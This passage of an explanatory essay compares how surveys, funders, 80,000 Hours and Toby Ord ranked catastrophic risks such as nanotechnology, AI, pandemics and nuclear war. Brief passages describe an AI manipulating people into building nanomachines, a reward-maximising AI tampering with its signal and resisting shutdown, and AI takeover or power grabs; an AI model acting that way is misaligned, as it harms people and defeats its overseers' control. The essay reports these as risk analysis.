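Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The 3% comes from multiplying a 16% chance of such AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that the AI would lead to it before 2040. The researcher thought two or three people should work on the subject at least half-time, mainly to lay foundations and watch for signs of faster progress.

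These guesses offer a rough check on the 2008 survey's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100. The median date is 2110, so halving the feasibility range gives a 10% to 35% chance that the technology exists by 2100. For the 5% to be right, the weapons would have to wipe out humanity in between one in seven and one in two of the cases where the technology arrives by then. That seems high for weapons whose makers would want to survive, though a later arrival date does not eliminate the risk.

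### Did the technology stall?

The simplest explanation for nanotechnology's fall in the rankings is that nobody got much closer to building a nanofactory. IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with individual atoms in 1989, but moving atoms one by one remained slow for decades. Drexler and Phoenix had thought ten years might be enough to build one, given the necessary investment. That investment was not made, and the ten years ended in about 2025. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field still in its early stages, with a literature often dominated by older, speculative papers.

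A stall in nanotechnology would also explain why it and AI were level in the 2008 survey but ranked differently later. Both were hypothetical then, but AI has since visibly improved.

Drexler blames the slow progress on misconceptions about feasibility, which discouraged a coordinated effort. Jones thinks the science is simply hard. If Drexler is right, the risk could return quickly once a government funded the research. Jones himself estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That ten-year total is a tenth of the United States' 2015 budget for all nanotechnology, which included nothing for a focused effort to build nanofactories.

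AI has recently begun to speed up some of the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that builds materials by moving individual molecules. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that the AI spent more than 25 hours making a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance. At the speed Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems*, a single device would perform about 90 billion operations in 25 hours.

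Drexler has long favoured a softer route through biological molecules. One example is DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold into designed shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports advances in sensors and drug delivery, but also continuing problems with stability, scale and manufacturing.

Some Chinese researchers expect faster progress in industry. Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, thinks atomic-scale manufacturing may take off commercially within ten years, partly because greater computing power makes precise design possible (高, 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). His examples include chips, sensors and optical films.

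None of this amounts to a factory that can make large objects or copy itself. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), which is sympathetic to Drexler's ideas, calls the nanofactory a long-term goal. The new work justifies continuing to watch the field, but not putting nanotechnology back at the top of a list.

### Did its advocates move to AI?

Nanotechnology never had many advocates. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. So few people were involved that a handful of departures could remove the subject from conferences and questionnaires.

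Some of the best-known figures turned to AI. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Drexler wrote a long report on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in 2019. The researcher who made the 2022 estimates believed that, among the people most concerned with humanity's long-term future, at most the equivalent of one person working half-time had studied nanotechnology strategy over the previous five years.

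Researchers' moves away from nanotechnology help explain why later surveys seldom asked about it. They explain less well why people who did consider the question gave low estimates. The stall in nanotechnology may also have caused the moves, since researchers have a good reason to switch when one technology stands still while another advances.

### Did AI absorb the risk?

Nanotechnology may also have left the rankings because analysts who still worry about it now count it as part of the risk from AI. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent machine that works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then persuades someone to mix the products into a first, primitive nanomachine. Nanotechnology is still dangerous in this scenario, but preventing the disaster means controlling the AI.

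The 2022 estimates fit this view, because well over half of the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 came from cases in which transformative AI arrived first. The researcher also thought planning for nanotechnology would probably be much less useful in those cases.

But Yudkowsky's chapter came out in the same year that the Oxford respondents gave nanotechnology weapons a separate 5%, so the idea that AI might build the machines was not enough to remove nanotechnology from the list. The idea became more persuasive once people expected powerful AI to arrive long before anyone could build a nanofactory without its help. They came to expect this because AI advanced while nanotechnology stalled. The stall is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations, and it probably contributed to the other two.

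If the AI category did absorb some of the nanotechnology risk, later estimates for AI include deaths that the 2008 respondents would have attributed to nanotechnology. Forecasters who give a single figure for AI seldom say what weapons they expect it to use, so there is no way to tell what share of their estimates those deaths make up.

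## How funders and career advisers ranked the risks

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the careers charity 80,000 Hours both ranked catastrophic risks by the value of extra effort. They started from the same three factors: how much is at stake, how much effort the problem already receives, and how far more effort would help. For example, Open Philanthropy set nanotechnology aside partly because it doubted that policy research would achieve much yet, a reason unrelated to how dangerous the technology is.

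### Turning three factors into a formula

Open Philanthropy devised the framework and called the factors importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. It renamed two of the factors and defined each one as a ratio:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
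- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

The formula includes neglectedness because the same sum is a larger proportional increase for a small field. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that has $10 million a year, but only a 0.1% increase for one that has $1 billion. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last but requires twice as much additional effort.

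Problems can differ by factors of thousands on each measure, so 80,000 Hours scored them on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. One point is therefore a factor of about three. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the user simply adds the three scores. The scale used in 2017 had these reference points for risks of extinction:

| Score | Scale: extinction risk removed by solving the problem | Neglectedness: annual spending | Solvability: share of the problem solved by doubling effort |
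|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |

### A worked comparison

Later figures from 80,000 Hours allow a comparison of pandemics with nuclear war, assuming that doubling the effort on either problem would remove 1% of the risk. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites estimates that biological catastrophe has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction within a century. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. *Nuclear weapons* puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01% over the same period, and current spending on the problem at around $1 billion a year. In 2026, 80,000 Hours put spending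 on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, and this comparison uses the lower figure.

| | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 12 | 10 |
| Neglectedness | 4 | 4 |
| Solvability | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The two-point gap means that an extra dollar does ten times as much good when spent on pandemics as on nuclear war. The ratios also imply a tenfold difference. An extra $1 million raises a $1 billion budget by 0.1%. If doubling the budget removes 1% of the risk, a 0.1% increase removes roughly 0.001% of it. That lowers the chance of extinction from a pandemic by about 1 in 100 million, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by about 1 in a billion.

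Different inputs could easily reverse this order. 80,000 Hours found estimates of existential risk from nuclear war ranging from 0.005% to 1%, and using the highest would raise nuclear war's total to 22. Counting only the $30 million a year that philanthropists spend on nuclear weapons issues would raise nuclear war's neglectedness score to about 7 and its total to 21, although a fair comparison would then count only philanthropic money for pandemics too. 80,000 Hours treated a gap of three points or fewer as a close call and claimed reasonable confidence only when the gap was four or more.

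### Open Philanthropy, 2014 to 2016

Open Philanthropy began comparing the three factors while it was still part of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It did so informally and never relied on a formula like this. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), Alexander Berger wrote that if he had to choose risks to work on that day, he would pick biosecurity first, then geoengineering, then AI. He defined a global catastrophe broadly, as anything from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to human extinction. He also warned that his colleagues might disagree.

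Like Bostrom, Berger argued that natural hazards were smaller threats than human-made ones because humanity had survived natural hazards for so long. He calculated that if humans had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, the probability of surviving 30 such periods would have been 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years, which is about 0.1% per century.

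This upper limit is useful but loose. If the natural risk were a tenth as high, or 0.01% per century, humanity would have had about a 74% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The argument also covers only extinction, since people would still be here to make the calculation if a plague or an eruption had once killed a fifth of humanity.

Berger acknowledged that the anthropic shadow could weaken the argument, but found that the evidence on particular hazards supported it. NASA had tracked 93% of the nearby asteroids large enough to risk a global catastrophe, and none of those was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. That left about a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an impact over the next century. He put the chance of an eruption that would cause major crop failures at less than 1% per century. Volcanoes might therefore be much more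 worrying than asteroids, but nobody could prevent an eruption, and scientists had only a limited ability to predict one.

Biosecurity came first because it covered a likely present danger, mainly influenza, and a possibly greater future one from new biotechnology. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working in the field. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came second. Reflecting sunlight away from Earth might be a cheap emergency response if warming proved worse than expected, but it might also cause conflict between countries, since even a small one could perhaps afford to act alone. Berger found only about $10 million a year in research funding for it.

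He put AI third, with little confidence. Most AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen credible researchers publish a rigorous assessment that justified this lack of concern, and he thought funding one might be worthwhile even if it showed they were right.

Berger left nuclear weapons out of the three because he saw the field as more crowded, not because he considered them less dangerous. He wrote that his three candidates could do more extreme harm than the other risks he had examined, "with the exception of nuclear weapons". GiveWell's *nuclear security* put foundations' spending on the subject at about $30 million a year. Apart from climate change, Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from philanthropists.

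The case for leaving out nuclear weapons therefore depended on counting philanthropic money separately. Berger did so on the grounds that governments and foundations work under different constraints, and that a small grant might influence a much larger public budget. This reasoning is sensible, but it could also apply to nuclear weapons. On the scale that 80,000 Hours later used, the difference between $30 million and a sum in the single-digit millions is one to three points, which a modest difference in scale or solvability could outweigh.

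Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, added a note to Berger's post saying he found AI considerably more promising. He accepted that there were reasons, including the balance of expert opinion, to think little useful preparation was possible yet. But he thought the stakes justified work on AI even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive because they were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing, but he guessed that they were inactive despite a reasonable chance that action would help.

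Within about half a year, Open Philanthropy had moved AI up to its second group of priorities, alongside geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work on several risks at once. Biosecurity remained the top priority. In early 2015, Open Philanthropy reported that it had sent two people to a conference on AI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. An open letter that followed the conference persuaded Open Philanthropy that a wide range of experts saw real risks and useful research to do. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to fund such research.

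Open Philanthropy rated the danger and the opportunities for donors separately, which makes it possible to see why each risk ranked where it did:

| Risk | Priority, early 2015 | Level of risk | Opportunities for philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left |
| Nanotechnology | 4 | Medium | Few known |
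| Asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate |

Open Philanthropy rated AI and biosecurity as equally dangerous, but ranked biosecurity higher because it could see more to fund there and because the field suited a full-time specialist. Musk's money had an unclear effect on AI's ranking, because it showed that serious people cared about the problem but left Open Philanthropy unsure what still needed funding.

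In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. It would get more senior staff time than any other area, though not necessarily more money. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, partly because he expected people to take precautions. He still gave AI priority because even a small chance of an enormous loss could justify the effort, and because few people were working to prevent such a loss.

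Karnofsky had long regarded AI as important and neglected, but doubted that anyone could do much about it yet. He thought the technology would change so much before transformative AI arrived that existing research would be irrelevant by then. He changed his mind for two reasons. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, current methods were more likely to resemble the eventual ones. He had also talked to researchers about specific problems they could already study. For example, an AI system that learns by maximising a reward signal might learn to tamper with the signal and resist being switched off, instead of doing what its designers wanted.

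### 80,000 Hours and its scores

80,000 Hours at first treated the catastrophic risks as a single cause rather than ranking them against each other. Its early list, *Which cause is most effective?*, gave that cause 4 out of 5 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. Research on setting priorities scored higher overall, and so did promoting effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might be biased because its parent charity worked on both.

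In 2016, 80,000 Hours listed individual risks and put AI first, where it has stayed. EA Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* records that AI scored highest of ten areas and was rated over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which scored lowest. 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016) ranked nuclear weapons lower for much the same reason as Berger. It said they could kill billions of people, but governments and think tanks already took a strong interest, so one more person would find it harder to make a difference.

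Robert Wiblin set out the numerical case for AI in a 2017 profile:

| Factor | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of annual funding |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk |

The total is 27, which by 80,000 Hours' conversion means that each extra worker would cut existential risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 300,000. The inputs give the same figure, because doubling the field would take about 100 more workers and remove 1% of a 3% risk.

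Nuclear war, with 18 points in the worked example, would be nine points behind AI. The figures come from different years, but taken at face value they imply that an extra dollar is about 30,000 times as useful when spent on AI as on nuclear war. 80,000 Hours did not believe that gaps this large were real. Some of its own scores implied differences of 10,000 times, and it warned that a very high score might be a mistake. Work on problems that seem less pressing can also turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw.

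Anders Sandberg, who had run the 2008 Oxford survey with Bostrom, ranked the risks in the same table of problems differently. In *Best problems to work on?*, he put nuclear war first, followed by biotechnology and then AI. Nuclear war seemed to him the most probable of the current dangers, and there was still some time to prepare for the dangers of biotechnology. But he thought AI might come first for a group like the Future of Humanity Institute, which could do something about how neglected the problem was.

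### Why the scores disappeared

80,000 Hours later stopped publishing numerical scores. Arden, its website director, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation had not really based its views on the estimates, and that the numbers gave a misleading impression of precision. The three factors still guided the ranking, but only informally.

Arden says that in the newer process she surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed them with colleagues, and then decided herself how to combine them, without a vote. She said her own views probably had an outsized influence. She also used the previous list as a starting point, so each list partly inherited its order from the one before. AI's long run in first place is therefore weaker evidence than ten independent annual judgements would be.

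Scale was the main reason 80,000 Hours ranked AI above factory farming. In *seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why factory farming ranked below other problems when the published ratings looked similar. According to the reply, AI and factory farming had similar ratings for neglectedness and solvability, but 80,000 Hours thought the scale of the AI problem was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI could affect the very long-term future.

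### The list from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, 80,000 Hours raised factory farming to roughly the same level as nuclear weapons and moved climate change to a lower category. Its framework can rank a problem lower because the world has started to deal with it. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* explains that annual spending on climate change had almost doubled in a few years, from about $640 billion to $1.265 trillion, and that extreme warming had become less likely.

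The larger reorganisation came in June 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* describes three main changes:

- Nuclear weapons lost their separate place and became part of great power conflict, because they account for much of the danger in the most worrying wars.
- AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or more, entered near the top. The earlier AI entry had mainly concerned systems that pursue goals of their own.
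- Research on priorities and the promotion of effective altruism, which had led the early list, came off it because they are ways of working on other problems.

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed its core problems in this order:

1. power-seeking AI systems
2. extreme power concentration
3. engineered pandemics
4. great power conflict
5. factory farming
6. global health
7. climate change

A second list, of "emerging priorities", had six entries, including the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human influence to AI. At least four were about AI.

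AI stayed first in 80,000 Hours' ranking although far more people now work on it. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working directly on AI safety in 2017. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, puts the number working on the alignment and control of AI at around 1,000. On the 2017 scale, a tenfold increase in staff lowers a problem's score by two points. 80,000 Hours kept AI first because it thought the stakes were exceptionally high and had come to see the problem as more urgent.

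Its introduction to the list has become slightly less definite about dates. The version Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, as "possibly arriving as soon as 2030". By March, the wording was "within the next decade", but the order of the list had not changed.

Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on helping people make the transition to advanced AI go well. It no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, and it acknowledges that its views on them will go out of date. The upper part of the 2026 list is therefore based on more recent research than the lower part.

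### Narrow problems and missing money

An analyst can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that malaria will look better than global health as a whole because malaria is an especially promising part of it.

Defining a problem narrowly does not by itself raise its score if the analyst is consistent. If someone divides a problem into ten equal parts, each part has a tenth of the scale, which lowers its score by two points, and a tenth of the spending, which raises it by two points, so the total stays the same. A narrow problem scores higher only if it is a more promising part of the whole, or if the analyst has taken the scale from a broad definition and the spending from a narrow one.

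It is easy to score a risk using the wrong spending figure. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours described climate spending of $1.265 trillion as about ten times the world's funding for biosecurity, which implies more than $100 billion for biosecurity. Its 2026 figure for preventing engineered pandemics was $1–2 billion. The two figures cover different activities and would produce neglectedness scores about four points apart. In the worked example, using the larger figure would lower the score for pandemics from 20 to 16, putting them behind nuclear war.

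80,000 Hours counted only work aimed directly at the problem and used the solvability score to account for everything else. If ordinary hospitals and vaccine companies already provide most of the protection against pandemics, doubling the specialist budget will solve less of the problem, so the solvability score should be lower. This is correct in principle, but it relies on whoever guesses the score to make the right adjustment.

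The 2025 reorganisation makes the definitions harder to compare. Nuclear weapons are now part of a broader problem, while AI has several narrower entries. Only a handful of people work on AI-enabled power grabs, so this problem looks far more neglected than AI risk as a whole. That may be a good reason to recruit more people to work on it, but the extra entries do not mean that AI has become more dangerous.

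### Problems that people neglect for a reason

A field may be neglected because others examined it and found nothing useful to do. Ageing causes a huge amount of illness but receives little direct research funding, partly because many scientists expect it to be very hard to treat. Open Philanthropy gave nanotechnology a low priority even though it was also neglected.

Supporters of the framework reply that neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem only when others have bad reasons for avoiding it. Catastrophic risks may be neglected for bad reasons. Berger observed that most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe may go to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account, and that the rest is spread so widely that no group has a strong incentive to lobby for it. With his 2014 question about AI, Karnofsky was trying to find out whether others had good or bad reasons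 for avoiding the problem. He later answered it by talking to researchers about the work they could do.

New fields can also offer increasing returns for a while. The first few researchers may define the questions and attract others, so the tenth may achieve more than the first. 80,000 Hours thought this could happen on a small scale but expected diminishing returns to be the norm. It also valued exploration, since a few people with modest resources can find out whether a neglected problem deserves more attention.

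How neglected a risk is also changes over time, so rankings need regular updates. Foundations later cut their funding for work on nuclear risk, which weakened the case for treating the field as crowded. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have reasoned similarly to the funders when they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000.

### Guessing what more work would achieve

80,000 Hours called solvability the hardest of the three factors to score. Researchers can measure how many lives a global health programme saved, but nobody can measure how much past work has reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, so those scores rely on judgement. If 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the work on AI would remove 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, AI's total score in 2017 would have been 25 instead of 27. An estimate of 10% would have raised it to 29.

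Scale can be just as uncertain. The 2017 scoring guide's example of a 16-point problem was eliminating both nuclear war and pandemics, equivalent to cutting extinction risk by 10 percentage points. The figures in the worked example above add up to about 0.11%, roughly a hundredth as much. The guide also allowed for other improvements to the long-term future, which may explain part of the difference, but a hundredfold gap changes the score by about four points.

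Some work may also make things worse. Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk could lead to inaccurate media coverage and then to harmful regulation. Wiblin warned that promoting AI as a strategic advantage could encourage an arms race. 80,000 Hours also sees a real risk that work on nuclear weapons could do harm. A logarithmic score cannot represent harm, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and even the lowest solvability score means that doubling the effort does a little good.

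The defence of such estimates is that even bad ones can help when the differences between problems are large enough. If one problem is a thousand times more promising than another, a tenfold error will not change their order. This supports using the estimates to choose between, for example, AI safety and education in rich countries, which 80,000 Hours considers 100 to 1,000 times less valuable to work on than its top problems. It gives much less support for using them to choose between pandemics and nuclear war.

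### How much future people count

80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations. Its 2026 career guide compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it could prevent a million future generations, assuming humanity would otherwise have lasted another 100 million years, with one generation per century.

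This choice greatly affects the gap between AI and nuclear war. 80,000 Hours put the chance of the worst outcomes at 1–10% for AI and 0.01% for nuclear war, a difference of 100 to 1,000 times. But most of nuclear war's danger to people alive today comes from wars that leave survivors. The 2022 superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%. With a population of 8 billion, that is at least 32 million expected deaths. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, a 1–10% chance of one would mean 80 to 800 million expected deaths. AI would still rank first on scale, but by a factor of at most 25.

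This rough calculation supports 80,000 Hours' reply to critics. The organisation says that AI and pandemics would plausibly still be its top problems if only people alive today mattered, provided that AI as capable as people is likely to arrive soon and transform the world. Without that forecast, or its other main assumptions about the future and about uncertain projects, factory farming and global health would rank higher. Someone who also gave no moral weight to animals might put global health first. For a reader who does not share 80,000 Hours' concern for the distant future, the ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

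The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether preventing extinction is as valuable as people who emphasise the distant future tend to assume. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, for ever. It would then survive nine more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. If the risk instead disappeared after this century and humanity could then last a million centuries, removing this century's risk would add 100,000 centuries on average. The benefit is enormous only if later generations also keep the risk very low, which a single career can do little to guarantee. Arden accepted that the value of reducing existential risk was probably not "astronomical", but still thought it very high.

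Other commenters on the forum objected that 80,000 Hours' advisers shared its outlook. One pointed out that all six named on its website had close links to effective altruism and concern for the long-term future. Arden replied that the organisation consulted many others, and that its main difficulty was finding credible experts who would give it their time. Another commenter, Vasco, suggested publishing several rankings, each for a different goal. He expected pandemics to rank first for reducing global catastrophic risk over the next few decades, and AI for reducing the risk of extinction this century.

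## Published tables of odds

Scoring frameworks need a probability for every risk, but for years the only full set published was the medians of the 2008 survey. Two later works tried to provide one, with named authors responsible for each number. The first was a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. The second was *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

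### Twelve risks and two levels of damage

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, started from a literature search, led by Baum, that found 178 publications. They compared the hazards in those publications with the priorities of organisations working on global risks, then held two workshops in January 2014, one with risk researchers in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. They included a hazard if it could permanently end civilisation and if people could reduce either its probability or its damage. They excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts because people could reduce neither.

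For each risk, "12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation" sought two probabilities, one for an "infinite impact" and one for reaching the "infinite threshold". An infinite impact means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, which is close to an existential catastrophe. The infinite threshold is a smaller disaster, but one big enough to start a chain of events that might end that way. Its provisional marker is the fairly quick death of two billion people.

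| Risk over the next 100 years | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Extreme climate change (over 200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
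| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |

The other two risks on the list, bad global governance and the collapse of the global economic and political system, have no estimates at either level.

As in the 2008 survey, the order depends on the threshold. Nuclear war and pandemics are each five times as likely as synthetic biology to pass the lower threshold, but less likely to cause permanent ruin. Dividing the second column by the first gives the chance that a disaster past the lower threshold causes permanent ruin, which is 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 50,000 for a pandemic. Pamlin and Armstrong explained that a pandemic would leave infrastructure and ecosystems intact, which would help the survivors. A synthetic pathogen would also leave them intact, but its implied chance is 1 in 100, presumably because someone might design it to kill everyone.

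If the worst outcome is counted as infinitely bad, every risk with any chance of causing it has infinite expected harm, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. These risks therefore tie on expected harm and can be ranked only by probability.

### The range for AI

Pamlin and Armstrong thought less was known about AI than about any other risk. Nobody could describe a dangerous AI in detail, let alone the steps that would lead to one, and the only estimates came from a small group that included many people "with a passion for AI". They therefore gave a range, which is the same in both columns because most experts assumed that an AI able to pass the threshold could probably also cause an infinite impact. Their endnotes cite the 2008 Oxford survey and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel, along with its readers' comments, as the sources for the range.

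Because AI's range begins at zero, it could rank anywhere on the list, but its rank is less uncertain for infinite impact than for the threshold. For infinite impact, AI ranks above every other named hazard unless its true probability is below 0.01%, the bottom thousandth of the range. For the threshold, it ranks first only if its true probability is above 5%.

Pamlin and Armstrong also included the 2008 survey among their sources for nanotechnology, but their figure for infinite impact is 500 times lower than the survey's median of 5% for extinction from nanotechnology weapons. They showed no calculation to explain the difference. Like Drexler before them, they considered new weapons far more likely than gray goo.

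They called all these numbers placeholders and warned that some might change by orders of magnitude. They also rated each risk separately for how well anyone understands the path to disaster, how much data exists and what kind of estimate is available. Few later tables include such ratings, which show that the asteroid figure was calculated and the AI figure was a guess.

### Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years. "Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values.

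| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
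| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and nuclear war for about half a percent. The table gives no separate odds for nanotechnology, which it groups with dystopian societies, radical scientific experiments, aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. The group's combined odds are 1 in 50, so the table implies that nanotechnology's are no higher than that.

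Ord discussed his estimates in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He described them as his own judgements and did not expect the book's account of each risk to compel readers to accept the numbers. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book calling these dangers "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

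Ord's total of 1 in 6 also reflects how he expected people to respond to the risks. If the world carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He halved it because he expected near misses and better arguments to make people take the risks more seriously, especially those from AI and engineered pandemics. The table's odds for these two risks are therefore lower than the odds he would give if nobody did more about them.

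### AI, nuclear war and permanent loss

Ord reached the AI figure of 10% by multiplying two estimates. He put the chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity within a century at about 50%, in line with surveys of AI researchers and the public. He put the chance that humanity would lose control of its future as a result at 20%. In support of the second estimate, he argued that humans control the future of other species because of their intelligence and ability to cooperate, and that a more capable system would end that advantage. He added that the people trying to align such systems with human values were finding it very hard.

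He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who preferred 2% would not disagree with him much, because a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five in such an uncertain area. He also thought the two figures would justify much the same actions.

Ord also calculated the nuclear figure in two steps. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%, which gives 0.1%. He had expected a higher figure when he started the book, but changed his mind partly because none of the researchers then working on nuclear winter suggested that it could kill everyone, although the astronomer Carl Sagan had once thought it could. Ord could not see why industrial society would end in New Zealand, for example, which has a long coastline for fishing and is an unlikely target, though it might have to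 do without imported microprocessors. He also noted that civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, so it might recover even if it collapsed everywhere.

Most of the remaining 2% comes from effects that nobody has modelled. Scientists did not propose nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age, so another such effect may still be undiscovered. A future arms race could also produce far larger arsenals.

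On these figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's prospects permanently. The gap in expected deaths is much smaller. If a full-scale war killed five billion people, as the more pessimistic nuclear-winter estimate implies, a 5% chance of war would mean 250 million expected deaths. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would mean 800 million. But Ord thought AI might keep humans alive as something worth studying while it pursued its own goals, and he would still count that as an existential catastrophe. If fewer than about three in ten AI catastrophes killed everyone, and the rest killed hardly anyone, nuclear war would rank above AI by expected deaths.

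### Natural and engineered pandemics

Ord rated engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. His estimate for natural pandemics relied on humanity's long survival, an argument Berger had also used. Modern travel weakens this argument, while modern medicine and a widely scattered population strengthen it. Ord guessed that these effects roughly cancel out.

The argument does not cover engineered diseases, because people have only recently become able to make them. Like Posner, Ord pointed out that a weapon designer can aim for a deadliness that evolution does not favour. He attributed little of the risk to scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and was more concerned about small groups that want to kill everyone. These groups are weak today, but techniques that at first require a leading scientist are soon within reach of students, so the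 number of people able to attempt such an attack keeps growing.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is the hardest in the table to check, because he has made only part of his case for it public. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had held back "quite a lot" about the worst possibilities, for fear of giving someone ideas. His caution is reasonable, but he conceded that readers cannot simply trust people who claim to have heard frightening things in private.

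### How far the tables agree

Readers can compare the three sets of estimates if they remember that the 2008 survey covered only extinction, while the other two also include unrecoverable collapse.

| Risk | 2008 survey | *12 Risks* (2015) | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.01% | 3% |
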